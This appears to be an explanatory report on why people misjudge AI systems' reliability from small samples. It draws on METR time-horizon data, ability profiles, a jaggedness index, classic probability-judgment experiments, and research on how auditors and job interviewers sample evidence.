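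For tasks near a model's time horizon, how long a task takes a person is a poor predictor of whether the model will succeed. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. If GPT-5 has an even chance of success on each run of the mixed tasks, the result of one run would correctly predict the next run on the same task about five times out of six. A prediction based only on the fact that the task takes a person about two hours would be right about half the time.

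The data are also weak on easy items, where users most want reliability. METR publishes horizons for 50% and 80% success but not for 99%. Measuring that level would take many more items, most of them very short, and a few broken ones could distort the result. If a model has a 50% horizon of ten hours and an 80% horizon of two hours, extending the fitted curve gives a 99% horizon of about three minutes. The true figure could be quite different, because Nguyen and Fithian found that the curve fits badly in that range.

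The best models occasionally get Google DeepMind's elementary questions wrong, which is more direct evidence that models can fail on questions people find easy. Bengio and colleagues mention a less obvious example from longer tasks, where leading systems had trouble recovering from their own basic errors.

METR's curve also applies only to the kind of work it tested. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work, so an agent with a two-hour horizon in software could have a horizon of a few minutes in another field. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks and scored substantially lower when assessors judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests.

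In November 2026 METR published a new version with much longer and more open-ended items, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes a report by MIT Technology Review, says that some abilities are still improving exponentially but that results are weaker where the work requires judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. An evaluator who had watched the models write software for hours without help could easily have expected them to do better on these tasks.

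The horizons are less precise than they look on the well-known chart. METR (2026) noted in March that its results were becoming more sensitive to analysis choices as models solved more of the older items, and that correcting one modelling mistake had cut recent horizons by up to 20%. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler calculated that a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between two people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling rate changed by less than 10% in every variant of that analysis. The data are therefore better evidence of how fast AI systems are improving than of whether a particular system can do a particular two-hour job.

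### Ability profiles

The time humans take on an item combines everything that makes it hard into a single number. Zhou, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues instead rate items on several scales of cognitive difficulty, such as how much specialist knowledge or reasoning they demand. They use a model's successes and failures to estimate the level it can handle on each scale, and these levels form its *ability profile*. An evaluator predicts the model's result on a new item by comparing the item's demands with this profile.

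If this works, it solves part of the lawyer's problem. Suppose her ten contract questions required careful reading but no arithmetic. They would be decent evidence about a tax question on the meaning of a clause, but poor evidence about one that requires a long calculation, even though both are about tax law. She could also choose her next few questions to test the demands that the first ten didn't test.

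The *ADELE technical blog* criticizes factor analysis for depending too much on the available tests. Psychologists spent decades assembling a set of tests broad enough to cover most of human intelligence, and AI systems may need a different set. As evidence of the problem, the blog cites one study of language models that found three factors and another that found only one.

Several dimensions seem to predict scores a little better than one, at least for whole benchmarks. When Zhu replaced the simple average of the other eleven benchmarks with three factors, the share of variance explained in the hidden scores rose from 77% to 81%. The advantage disappeared with a different family of prediction methods. Zhu derived the factors from the scores, not from ratings of what each item demands, so this is only indirect evidence about ability profiles. The gain could well be larger for single items,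 because their particular demands do not average out.

Profiles are limited by the scales people think to include. Counting the letters in "strawberry" would rate as undemanding on most scales a psychologist might draw up. Those scales would not measure the effect of tokens, which led early chatbots to miscount. A profile can predict such failures only after someone has noticed them and added a scale for them.

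### The jaggedness index

In January 2026, Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a jaggedness index, J, which measures how unevenly a model performs across tasks. For each task, they calculate z, the number of human standard deviations by which the model's score is above or below the human average. They limit z to between -3 and 3 so that one vastly superhuman ability cannot dominate the index. J is the standard deviation of the z values across tasks.

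Their worked example compares two Gemini models on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles.

| | AIME 2025 | z | ARC-AGI-1 | z | Average z | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human average (standard deviation) | 6.24 (3.5) | | 64.2% (22.8) | | | |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.20 | 1.99 | 41% | −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 14.25 | 2.29 | 75% | 0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |

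The newer model improved at both tasks, but much more at the puzzles, where the older model had been weaker, so the index J fell from 1.50 to 0.91. Morris and colleagues present this only as an illustration of the method and leave real measurement to later work. With two tasks, J is half the distance between two numbers, and a different pair of benchmarks could easily have made it rise.

The example also shows how a benchmark's ceiling can lower the index. AIME has only 15 points, so z cannot go above 2.50 there, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was already at 1.99. Any successor that gained 12 percentage points or more on the puzzles would have scored as less jagged, however much better it had become at mathematics. The index also depends on which humans the models are compared with. AIME entrants are unusually good at mathematics, and a comparison with the general public would presumably raise both models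 to the cap of 3 and lower the index from about 2.0 to about 1.3.

Larger datasets do not show whether jaggedness is growing or shrinking. Krakauer comes closest to measuring a trend, using four benchmarks and grouping models by release date. The first component captured 92% of the variance among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64% among those released from September 2024 on. This drop could mean that models are becoming more specialized, but the last group contains only four models, which Krakauer says is too few to confirm the change. Scores on some of the benchmarks were also close to the maximum by then, which left little variation to correlate. When Krakauer added models one at a time in order of release and recalculated the share for all the models included so far, it stayed above 90%.

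Even a firm result of this kind would only show how much models differ from one another. Models could become more alike while all of them moved further from the human pattern, or become more specialized while each lost its most absurd weaknesses. Settling the question would require giving the same broad set of tasks to people and to several generations of models, and the tasks would have to be hard enough that the best models could still improve.

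## Laboratory studies of how people judge from small samples

Since the 1960s, psychologists have compared people's judgments with probability theory, mostly in experiments with coins, card decks and urns full of poker chips. None of the classic experiments involved AI, but the experimenters knew how the evidence was generated, so they could calculate the right answer and see in which direction people erred.

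### The law of small numbers

Tversky and Kahneman (1971), in *Belief in the law of small numbers*, asked 84 people at two psychology meetings to suppose that an experiment on 20 subjects had given a statistically significant result (z = 2.23). They then asked for the probability that ten more subjects, analysed separately, would also give a significant result.

The median estimate of the chance that the second group would also give a significant result was 85%, but a reasonable estimate is about 48%. Even if the effect is exactly as large as the first group suggested, halving the sample divides the expected z by the square root of 2, lowering it from 2.23 to 1.58. The second test requires 1.645, so the chance of a significant result is slightly under half. Only nine of the 84 respondents answered between 40% and 60%, and the mathematical psychologists did no better than the rest.

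Tversky and Kahneman explained the error by proposing that people expect even a small random sample to look like the population it came from. They called this belief the law of small numbers, because it applies the law of large numbers to samples far too small for it. If infants have no preference between two toys, there is still a three in eight chance that at least four of the first five in a study will prefer the same toy. Many psychologists who see that result will already feel that infants like the toy better. The same arithmetic applies to a buyer who tries two AI assistants on five prompts and prefers one of them four times.

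The belief also makes people too harsh on results that differ from the first ones. Another question described a doctoral student who had found a surprising effect in 40 animals and then repeated the study with 20 more, the number the respondents had themselves recommended. The second result was in the same direction but was not statistically significant. The most common advice was to look for an explanation of the difference between the two groups, although chance could easily have produced it. Tversky and Kahneman remark that someone who always finds a cause for such differences never gets to observe sampling variation.

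An evaluator can easily make this mistake with an AI system. Suppose an assistant answers nine out of ten questions correctly one week and seven out of ten the next. If its true success rate stayed at 80%, two scores on ten questions would still differ by at least two about 39% of the time, so the drop alone doesn't show that the developer has made the assistant worse.

### Sample size

The best-known test of whether people understand sample size is the hospital problem, which Kahneman and Tversky published in 1972. It asks which of two hospitals, one with 45 births a day and the other with 15, records more days on which at least 60% of the babies are boys. The correct answer is the smaller hospital, where this happens on about 30% of days, compared with 12% at the larger one. *Errors in Probabilistic Reasoning and Judgment Biases* (Benjamin, 2018) reports that more than half the participants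 said "about the same", and the others divided roughly equally between the two hospitals. Several dozen later studies with variants of the problem replicated the finding.

Kahneman and Tversky also asked three groups of people to estimate how often each percentage of boys would occur among 10, 100 or 1,000 births. The groups gave practically the same distribution. A later team offered payment for accuracy and asked about 10, 1,000 and a million coin flips, and the three distributions were identical.

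People take some account of sample size, but how much depends on how the question is worded. In a study that Benjamin describes, participants considered two centres where men registered for military service, one registering 25 men a day and the other 100. Only 8% correctly said that the small centre would have more days with an average height above six feet. When the question was instead which centre's average height would be closer to the national average, 59% correctly chose the large centre. People seem to know that larger samples are more accurate without seeing that small samples therefore produce extreme results more often. An evaluator might likewise agree that 100 test questions are better than ten and still be very impressed by a perfect score on ten.

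Many people also mistakenly believe that a sample's reliability depends on the share of the population it includes, which could make evaluators too sceptical. In one experiment, participants had to guess the majority colour in an urn, and they could take either 9 draws from an urn of 10 beads or 15 draws from an urn of 100. They replaced each bead before drawing again, so 15 draws were more informative, but 72 of 110 participants preferred 9. Someone who reasons this way could dismiss a sample of 500 answers from an AI service because the service produces millions a day, but if the answers were really chosen at random, that total is irrelevant.

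### The proportion and the number of observations

Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky (1992) measured how much weight people give to each part of a result such as "10 out of 17". They told 16 Stanford students that a coin landed on one side three times out of five when spun, but didn't say which side. The students saw the results of some spins and judged how likely it was that the coin favoured heads.

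Each head multiplies the odds that the coin favours heads by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. The correct answer therefore depends only on how many more heads than tails there are. The students did not treat three heads in three spins and ten heads in seventeen as equally strong evidence, although both leave a surplus of three heads and so give odds of 1.5³, or about 3.4 to 1.

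| Heads in the sample | Correct probability | Median judgment |
|---|---|---|
| 3 out of 3 | 77% | 85% |
| 10 out of 17 | 77% | 59.5% |
| 5 out of 5 | 88% | 92.5% |
| 19 out of 33 | 88% | 60% |

Participants were somewhat too confident after a short run of all heads and much too cautious after a longer, mixed record. Griffin and Tversky concluded that people focus on the strength of the evidence, here the proportion of heads, and give too little weight to the amount of evidence. In the published estimate, the proportion of heads had almost three times as much influence as the number of spins, when the two should count equally. Benjamin could not reproduce that figure from the published medians and got a ratio of six. In his own analysis of many experiments, the ratio was about two. The size of the imbalance is therefore uncertain, but in all three estimates the proportion had more influence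 than the number of spins.

The coin is a simpler case than an AI system because the students knew it had only two possible biases. An evaluator estimating an unknown success rate does need the proportion of successes. The lesson for evaluators is that people adjust their confidence too little for the number of trials.

The same draft describes a related error, in which people consider how well the evidence fits the hypothesis they have in mind but forget to consider how well it fits the alternative. Fifty students judged, from seven heads in twelve spins, how likely a coin was to be of a type that lands heads 60% of the time. When the only other type landed heads 50% of the time, the correct answer was 54%, and the students' median answer was 55%. When the other type landed heads 25% of the time, the correct answer was 95%, but the median was only 65%.

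The lawyer from the first section could similarly take a right answer about contracts as evidence of a good assistant, because a good assistant would give that answer. If the question was easy, a poor assistant would probably have given it too.

People are also overconfident when they predict the behaviour of someone they have met only briefly. Griffin and Tversky had students who didn't know each other talk for five minutes and then predict whether the other would cooperate or take advantage in a game. The students were 83% confident in these predictions on average, but right 68% of the time. When they predicted their own choices, they were 84% confident and right 81% of the time. They formed a strong impression of the other student and did not discount it enough for being based on such a short conversation.

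### Experiments in which people infer too little

In the largest body of experimental evidence, people infer too little from a sample, rather than too much as in the studies described so far. In a typical experiment, one urn contains 70% red chips and 30% blue, and another has the proportions reversed. The experimenter picks an urn at random and draws eight red chips and four blue. When asked how likely it is that the chips came from the mostly red urn, most people say 70% or 80%, but the correct answer is 97%.

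Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2024), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, count 500 treatment blocks from 21 papers of this kind in Benjamin's survey of the literature. Underinference was by far the more common error. Benjamin measures it with an exponent c. When the true likelihood ratio, which measures signal strength, is L, people act as if it were L^c. Correct reasoning gives a c of 1, and underinference gives a c below 1. Across the experiments in his main analysis, c averaged 0.20, and 0.38 in those that paid participants for accuracy.

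These are large errors. If the lawyer's ten right answers favour a strong assistant over a weak one by 59,000 to 1, a person with a c of 0.38 would treat them as favouring it by only about 65 to 1. The calculation is rough because c varies from problem to problem, and tends to be lower for larger samples and more informative observations. After a single observation it averaged 0.70, or 0.86 with payment, so people typically infer slightly too little even then.

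Part of the explanation is again that people look at the proportion. Kahneman and Tversky described two decks, one with a certain mark on two thirds of its cards and the other with the mark on one third. They varied the sample size but kept the share of marked cards at two thirds. After 4 marked cards out of 6, the median participant was 68% sure that the sample came from the deck with more marked cards. The median was 70% both after 8 out of 12 and after 40 out of 60. The correct answers are 80%, 94% and 99.9999%.

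Benjamin, Rabin and Raymond modelled this insensitivity, which they call *non-belief in the law of large numbers*. Suppose a coin lands heads exactly half the time. A person with this bias expects a sample of flips to behave as if someone had first drawn a slightly different rate for that sample, perhaps 45% or 58%, and then flipped a coin with that rate. A million flips reveal the drawn rate very precisely, but the person thinks that rate may still differ noticeably from the coin's true one. They therefore stay uncertain about the true rate however large the sample, and their prior belief continues to influence their estimate.

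The model predicts that people will pay less than they should for a very large sample because they don't expect it to settle the question. Benjamin mentions this as a possible reason why people so often rely on anecdotes. The model also predicts that the grouping of evidence matters. A person who updates after each of 100 observations ends up with the correct belief, but a person who receives the same observations as one summary infers far too little. A manager may therefore be persuaded less than they should be by a table of 1,000 test results, and more by their own daily experience with the assistant, because it arrives answer by answer. Real people may not group evidence so neatly, and Benjamin notes that few experiments have examined how they group it.

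The urn experiments may have given a different result from the study of the 84 psychologists because the tasks differed. The psychologists predicted a new sample from an old one without being told the size of the true effect. People in the urn experiments knew both possible compositions and only had to say which one they were looking at. Evaluators of AI do both kinds of task, but usually without being told what a strong or a weak system looks like. Griffin and Tversky proposed that looking mainly at the proportion explains both results, because it makes people overconfident about small samples with fairly strong effects, which the psychologists considered, and too cautious about larger samples with moderate proportions, which the urn experiments used.

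### Weak and strong signals

Augenblick and colleagues offer another reconciliation that applies even to a single observation. They noticed that the urn experiments had mostly used informative evidence. In all the papers where people saw one draw from a symmetric pair of urns, the majority colour made up at least 60% of each urn. They suspected that people would infer too much from less informative draws.

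The reasoning is that people can usually tell which way a signal points but are unsure how strong it is. If they are aware of this uncertainty, they will move their estimate of its strength towards a moderate value, and so overestimate weak signals and underestimate strong ones.

To test this, the researchers showed 500 people a single card from one of two decks. One deck had more diamonds and the other more spades, in proportions that ranged from nearly even to about 95 to 5. Participants treated very weak evidence as more than twice as strong as it was, and very strong evidence as about two thirds as strong as it was. They switched from overestimating to underestimating the evidence when about 64% of the cards in a deck were of its more common suit, so that a card favoured one deck by about 1.8 to 1. A second experiment with 500 participants found the same pattern when one deck was more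 likely than the other at the start.

In a more natural setting, the researchers then asked five hundred basketball fans to estimate a team's chance of winning as a game unfolded. The fans reacted too much to baskets in the first quarter, which are weak evidence of the final result, and too little to baskets in the fourth quarter, when one can decide the game. Prices in sports betting and in options on American shares showed a similar pattern, moving too much when the outcome was still far off. The evidence from markets is less direct, because nobody can calculate the correct price and the researchers had to infer signal strength from the time remaining.

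The doubling applies to small changes in confidence. According to the curve that Augenblick and colleagues fitted to the first card experiment, a card that should have raised confidence from 50% to 51% raised it to about 52%, while one that should have raised it from 50% to 95% raised it only to about 88%. If a person tries one easy question and becomes convinced that an AI system is brilliant, this overreaction can explain only a small part of the jump.

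A larger part of the error may come from misjudging how informative the answer is. Augenblick and colleagues assume that people's estimates of the strength of evidence are noisy but right on average, and they acknowledge that the pattern can fail when the estimates are systematically biased. Such a bias is likely with AI. If an evaluator reads a language model's answer as she would read a job candidate's, her estimate of its strength as evidence will be too high even before she shades it towards the middle.

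People can also change their minds too much because they give too little weight to what they already knew, an error called base-rate neglect. In another of Griffin and Tversky's experiments, students knew there was a 90% chance that a coin favoured heads and then saw five heads in ten spins. This result is equally likely whichever side the coin favours, so their estimate should have stayed at 90%, but the median answer was 60%. Similarly, a buyer who has good reason to expect an assistant to be reliable may lose too much confidence in it after an inconclusive trial.

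A newer theory suggests that the weak-and-strong pattern does not hold everywhere. In *Biases in Belief Updating Within and Across Domains*, Bastianello and Imas (2026) assume that a signal's strength depends on several features, and that people adjust only partly for each. When people neglect one feature, they overreact to weak signals and underreact to strong ones. When they neglect several, their insensitivity to one feature can make them too sensitive to another, so they overreact to both weak and strong signals. They report experiments that support the model. The strength of an AI's answer as evidence also depends on several features, including how hard the question was, who chose it and how closely it resembles the intended use, so evaluators could overreact even to fairly strong evidence.

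### How alike people think the members of a kind are

One observation is sometimes enough to support a generalization, and Nisbett, Krantz and colleagues (1983) examined when people think it is in *The Use of Statistical Heuristics in Everyday Inductive Reasoning*. They asked students to imagine exploring a little-known island, where they find a blue bird of an unfamiliar kind called the shreeble, meet a brown-skinned, obese man from a local people called the Barratos, and test a sample of a rare element called floridium, which burns with a green flame. The students then estimated what share of all shreebles, Barratos and floridium samples would have the same properties. Other students made these estimates after hearing about three or twenty cases instead of one.

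A single sample of floridium was practically enough for the students to generalize, and they were nearly as willing to generalize about the skin colour of the Barratos. They were much more cautious about obesity, where their estimates rose with the number of people they heard about. When asked why, they cited how much members of a kind vary in the property. Samples of an element all burn the same way, while people in the same place differ in weight.

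This reasoning is sensible and resembles how a hierarchical model uses the intraclass correlation. But it depends on an accurate sense of how much things vary, which the students had from ordinary life. For AI systems, everyday experience offers two misleading comparisons, one with ordinary software and one with a person. Both suggest more uniformity than a jagged system has. For example, a calculator that adds two numbers correctly will also add the next two correctly, so someone who thinks of an AI assistant as a program may treat its answers like samples of floridium.

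The assumption can also be wrong in the other direction. Someone who thinks contract law and organic chemistry have nothing in common might ignore a model's results in one when judging the other, although strong correlations between benchmarks suggest those results are informative.

### Examples that someone selected

People often generalize from an example even when they know it is unrepresentative. Hamill, Wilson and Nisbett (1980), in *Insensitivity to Sample Bias*, showed students a videotaped interview with a man who they said was a prison guard. He was humane in one version and brutal in the other. They told some students that he was typical of guards, others that he was highly unusual, and the rest nothing about how typical he was. Students who saw the humane guard thought better of prison guards in general than those who saw the brutal one, even when they knew that he was unusual.

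The guard was a vivid character, so the interview may have influenced the students more through feeling than through reasoning. *What You See Is All There Is*, a 2020 paper by Benjamin Enke, reports an experiment with no vivid material. It paid participants for accurately estimating a number from a set of signals, which were also numbers. They saw one signal directly, but the rule for showing them the others favoured those on the same side as the first. Participants knew the rules, so they could have allowed for the missing signals, but a substantial fraction averaged only the ones they saw. Further treatments suggested that many of these people never thought of the missing signals, and that the error became more common as the problem became more complicated.

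This matches other research Benjamin reports, in which people treat the average of a sample as a fair estimate without asking how the sample came about. For AI, the obvious parallel is a product demonstration. Viewers know that the company chose the example, but they may not think about the failed attempts it left out.

### Rare events

People treat rare events differently depending on whether they read about them or experience them. In *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), Hertwig, Barron and colleagues offered people a choice between losing 3 points for certain and taking a 10% chance of losing 32. Of those who read this description, 64% chose the certain loss. Others got no description and learned about the two options by pressing buttons and seeing what happened, as many times as they liked. Only 28% of this group chose the certain loss.

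The main reason is that participants stopped sampling early. Across the experiment's problems, the typical participant looked at about 15 outcomes in total, or seven or eight per option. An event with a 10% chance never appears in 48% of seven-draw samples, and those samples would make the risky option look completely safe.

Small samples explain only part of the gap between judgments from experience and judgments from description. In a 2009 study, Ungemach, Chater and Stewart made sure that participants learning from experience saw the rare outcome as often as its probability implied. These participants still gave it less weight than people who read a description did. This may be because people give more weight to recent outcomes, which usually don't include the rare one.

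People who use an AI system every day learn from experience, while those who read about its failures in the news learn from description. Regular users could hardly worry about an invented citation that news readers worry about too much. The comparison with laboratory studies is loose, though, because news stories rarely state a probability.

### Five predictions for people who judge AI

These experiments suggest how people will judge AI systems, though some of the predictions rest on firmer evidence than others.

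1. The score will count for more than the number of trials. Evaluators will tend to trust an assistant that got 5 out of 5 right more than one that got 45 out of 50. With the uniform prior from the lawyer's calculations, the second assistant has the higher estimated success rate, 88% against 86%, and it is also the safer choice. The probability that its true rate exceeds 70% is over 99%, compared with 88% for the first. This prediction has strong support, since people neglected the number of observations in many different tasks, including some that paid them to be accurate.

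2. One weakly informative answer will move beliefs too much, and a long record will move them too little. Suppose a strong assistant gets a certain question right 60% of the time and a weak one 50%. A right answer should raise an evaluator's confidence in "strong" from 50% to 54.5%, and most evaluators will probably go higher. The same people should stay too uncertain after a thousand answers, especially if they see them as a single summary. The second half of the prediction is the safer one, because underinference from large samples is among the most consistent findings in the field. The first half depends on evaluators recognizing roughly how weak the answer is as evidence. If they judge its strength as they would for a person, the error could be much larger than in the card experiments.

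3. Results will transfer too far between tasks that evaluators assume are alike. A person who sees an assistant summarize a contract well will expect it to spot a missing clause, because a human lawyer who can do one can usually do the other. The experiment with the island shows that assumptions about uniformity govern generalization, but it doesn't show that people hold the wrong assumptions about AI. To test that, researchers would have to compare the transfer people expect between two tasks with the correlation that AI systems actually show.

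4. Evaluators will ignore how someone chose the examples. If one group sees a successful answer drawn at random and another sees the same answer labelled as the best of 20 attempts, the second group should learn much less from it about the system's reliability. The prediction is that the label will make too little difference. An explicit label is a demanding test, since it brings the missing attempts to mind, and people may do worse with an ordinary demonstration that leaves them to think of the other attempts themselves.

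5. Evaluators will discount rare failures that they have not seen. If an assistant makes a serious mistake in one answer out of fifty, 55% of users who check 30 answers will find no mistake, and most of them will probably worry too little. The other 45% will find at least one. If they take their own sample at face value, they will put the failure rate at 3.3% or more, when it is really 2%. A survey of users could therefore find a complacent majority and an alarmed minority, even though all of them had used the same system and reported their experience accurately.

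## Studies of accountants and interviewers who judge from samples

Auditors and job interviewers draw conclusions from samples for a living, unlike many participants in the laboratory studies, who were students judging coins and urns with little to lose by being wrong. Decades of research on both professions suggest that professional training and rules reduce some of the errors but don't remove them.

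### The two risks in an audit

Auditors can rarely check every transaction in a company's accounts, so they check a sample and infer how much error the rest contains. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the rules for audits of listed companies. Its sampling standard, *AS 2315*, distinguishes two risks. *Incorrect acceptance* means approving a balance that contains a material misstatement, an error large enough to matter to people who rely on the accounts. *Incorrect rejection* means concluding that a sound balance contains such an error.

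The standard treats incorrect acceptance as the more serious danger. An auditor who wrongly rejects a balance will normally do more checks, which will usually reveal the mistake, so the main harm is lost time. If the auditor wrongly accepts a balance, the error in it may stay in the accounts.

Evaluators of AI run the same two risks but may find a wrong rejection harder to correct. Like the users in Gans's model, they may stop using a system for a task after an early failure and never discover that they were wrong.

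One of the standard's examples concerns a company's internal controls, such as a rule that a manager must approve every payment. Suppose the auditor can tolerate a control that fails up to 5% of the time. If a sample of 60 payments contains no failures, the auditor may accept the control, because a control with a 5% failure rate would produce no failures in only 4.6% of such samples. If the sample contains two failures, the auditor may have to conclude that the risk is too high. Two out of 60 is 3.3%, which is below the tolerable rate, but a control with a 5% failure rate would produce two or fewer failures in 42% of such samples.

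Auditors may choose the size of a sample by judgment instead of calculating it, but under the standard the sample should ordinarily be at least about as large as an efficient statistical one. Every item in the population must have a chance of selection, and the auditor must project any errors in the sample to the whole population. If a sample of 50 items from a population of 1,000 contains $3,000 of overstatements in total, the auditor can estimate $60,000 for the population.

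### How auditors choose and read samples

Qualified people do make the mistakes these rules are aimed at. Uecker and Kinney (1977), in *Judgmental evaluation of sample results*, studied practising certified accountants and classified their errors by type and severity. An accountant might go wrong, for example, when comparing a sample that has no errors in 20 items with one that has two in 150. The larger sample is much stronger evidence that the true error rate is below 5%. If the rate were 5%, a sample of 150 would have two or fewer errors less than 2% of the time, while a sample of 20 would have none 36% of the time. Someone who looks mainly at the proportion of errors, as people did in the coin experiments, would wrongly choose the sample of 20 as the stronger evidence.

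Large audit firms deal with this partly by setting sample sizes in advance. Christensen, Elder and Glover (2015) surveyed the sampling experts of six large firms for *Insights into Large Audit Firm Sampling Policies*. When planning tests of controls, the firms typically assumed they would find no failures, and the settings they reported imply samples of 22 to 59 items. If no failures turn up, a sample of 22 gives 90% confidence that a control fails less than 10% of the time, and a sample of 59 gives 95% confidence that it fails less than 5% of the time. The lawyer stopped worrying about invented cases after trying fewer than half as many items as the smallest of these samples.

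Auditors use judgment to set some of the inputs to a sample-size formula. The PCAOB standard includes a planning model in which the acceptable overall risk is the product of four probabilities: the chance that a material error arises, that the company's controls miss it, that the auditor's other checks miss it, and that the sample misses it. If the overall limit is 5% and the auditor puts the first three at 100%, 50% and 30%, the allowed risk for the sample is 0.05/(1 × 0.5 × 0.3), or 33%. For a test that tolerates errors in 5% of items, raising the allowed risk from 5% to 33% would cut the number of clean items required from 59 to 22.

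Using other evidence this way is sensible, provided that the evidence exists. The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which regulates auditors in Britain, reviewed seven firms' methods and papers from eight inspections. The FRC's *Thematic Review Audit Sampling* (2023) reports that some teams had overestimated what their other checks showed and had therefore tested too few items to support a conclusion. They rarely wrote down their reasons. In two cases, the team made the opposite misjudgment and tested more items than it needed. But when the FRC entered the same scenario into all seven firms' calculators, the required sample sizes ranged only from 71 to 79, so the formulas differed little.

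Some auditors also change their assessments after seeing the sample size those assessments produce. Farewell (2001), in *Factors Influencing Working Backwards Among Auditors*, gave 110 auditors a case about a maker of small appliances. They entered their assessments into a program, which calculated a sample size and then let them change what they had entered. The main analysis left out 40 auditors who had worked with their own firm's formula but had never used it before. Of the other 70, 21 changed their entries. Among auditors who made changes, the sample size fell for some, rose for others and stayed the same for the rest. Auditors who used their own firm's formula made changes about as often as those who used an unfamiliar one.

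The average change in Farewell's experiment was not statistically significant, so it doesn't show that auditors generally use this freedom to save work. Two earlier experiments that Farewell describes are more suggestive, because auditors who supplied the inputs without knowing how the formula would combine them ended up with larger samples than those who could see the formula.

Auditors can also bias a sample by how they choose its items. Many select items "haphazardly", without a system but trying to avoid any pattern. Journal of Accountancy's *Research Summary 22* (2001) describes an experiment in which 142 accounting students did this with simulated inventory bins and vouchers. The size and location of the items influenced what they picked. Larger samples were about as biased as smaller ones, although experts had recommended doubling the sample as a remedy. Five of the six firms in the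 survey by Christensen and colleagues allowed haphazard selection in tests of controls, and only one of the five required a larger sample when auditors used it. The FRC found that some teams had recorded haphazard selections as random.

Someone who tests a chatbot by typing whatever comes to mind is also choosing a haphazard sample. Typing more questions of the same sort will make the result more stable but not more representative.

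### Errors that auditors set aside

When auditors find an error in a sample, the rules require them to project it to the rest of the accounts. They are often reluctant to do this when the error looks like a one-off. In a 1986 study by Burgstahler and Jiambalvo, a large majority favoured "isolating" errors that appeared unique, counting them once and not projecting them.

Burgstahler and Jiambalvo illustrated the problem with an urn in which red objects stand for errors. An auditor draws some red balls and one red cube, decides that the cube is the only one of its kind, and projects only the balls onto the rest of the urn. Even if the urn contains no other cubes, it could contain red cones and discs. In real accounts every error has some unusual feature, so an auditor looking for a reason to call one unique will usually find it.

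In *Isolating and correcting errors while auditing accounts*, Hendriks, Kraaikamp and colleagues (2004) calculated how much damage isolating errors can do, after the Netherlands Court of Audit asked mathematicians to look into a long dispute about the practice. In their example, an auditor samples 100 euros from an account of €1 million and can accept a total error of up to €40,000. The sample contains one error, which puts the usual upper bound on the total error at €47,500, so the auditor can't approve the account. But the error is in personnel costs, which make up €200,000 of the account. The auditor checks all the personnel costs and finds only €5,000 of error. The sample from the remaining €800,000 had no errors, so the upper bound for that part is €30,000, by the same rule of three that applies to the lawyer's clean answers. The new upper bound for the whole account is €35,000, and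 the auditor approves it.

An auditor who fully examines only the groups where a sample turned up errors, and relies on the clean sample for the rest, gives a bad account a second chance to pass. Hendriks and colleagues modelled this procedure for an account with a true error rate of 5%, above the limit of 4%. They divided the account into equal groups before drawing a sample of about 120. The chance of wrongly approving the account should have been at most 5%. It stayed below 4% with up to six groups, but was 11.5% with seven and 59% with seventeen. Every group in the model had the same error rate, so the clean samples were due to chance.

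When the auditor treated every error as unique, the results were far worse. An account with an error rate of 11% was almost certain to pass, and the chance of passing fell below 5% only when the error rate exceeded 24%. Hendriks and colleagues were looking for bad cases, so these figures don't describe typical audits.

Auditors are sometimes right to set an error aside. Wheeler, Dusenbury and Reimers showed that leaving out an unusual error biases the estimate slightly but can bring it closer to the truth on average, if other unusual errors are very rare. In an experiment reported in *The Effect of Containment Information and Error Frequency on Projection* (1994), Dusenbury, Reimers and Wheeler found that auditors respond to evidence that an error is confined to one part of the accounts. The 78 state auditors in *Investigating Error Projection Among State Auditors* (2003) tended to project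 systematic errors. But an auditor who has just found an error has a motive to believe that it is confined.

When an AI assistant fails, a tester can likewise count the failure against it or excuse it, as people do when they blame tokenization for miscounted letters. The Dutch calculation suggests that such excuses are fairly safe if the tester defines a few categories in advance and thoroughly examines any category where a failure occurs, but dangerous if each failure gets its own category.

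Some evidence suggests that experience and firm rules help. *The Effects of Audit Structure and Experience on Auditors' Decisions* (1997) reports that 141 practising auditors from five large firms judged six errors each, and that those with more experience of the task or more structured firm methods were more likely to project the errors. The study compared existing firms and careers, so other differences between them could explain the result. Durney, Elder and Glover (2014), in *Field Data on Accounting Error Rates and Audit Sampling*, examined 160 real samples that one large firm took after the United States tightened its audit laws in 2002. The samples were larger than in earlier research, and the auditors evaluated the errors better. However, the experts Christensen and colleagues surveyed, also after the change in the law, described errors in samples as one of the biggest problems for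 their teams. One said that teams sometimes fail to project an error because it is small, without seeing how large it could become across the whole population.

### Interviewers

A job interviewer has less evidence than an auditor. In an unstructured interview, the interviewer asks whatever seems useful and forms an overall impression, usually in under an hour. *Belief in the unstructured interview* (Dana, Dawes and Peterson, 2013) tested two reasons why people trust such interviews too much. One is "sensemaking", the ability to fit almost any answer into a coherent picture of the person. The other is "dilution", in which irrelevant information weakens the influence of relevant information.

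In one study, students predicted the grades of fellow students. They knew useful facts such as earlier grades, and for some predictions they also interviewed the person. In one version, the interviewee secretly answered at random. Participants formed impressions just as confidently from random answers as from real ones, and interviews made their predictions worse. Watching an interview instead of conducting it did little to help. In a further study, people said they would rather have an interview with random answers than no interview.

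The participants were students, not professional recruiters, so the experiments don't show whether experience makes a difference. But they do show that a conversation can easily make people more confident without informing them, and can lead them to neglect better evidence. A buyer who has an assistant's results on 500 relevant questions and then chats with it for twenty minutes may well predict its performance worse than a buyer who has only the results. Dana and colleagues recommend dropping unstructured interviews from hiring decisions.

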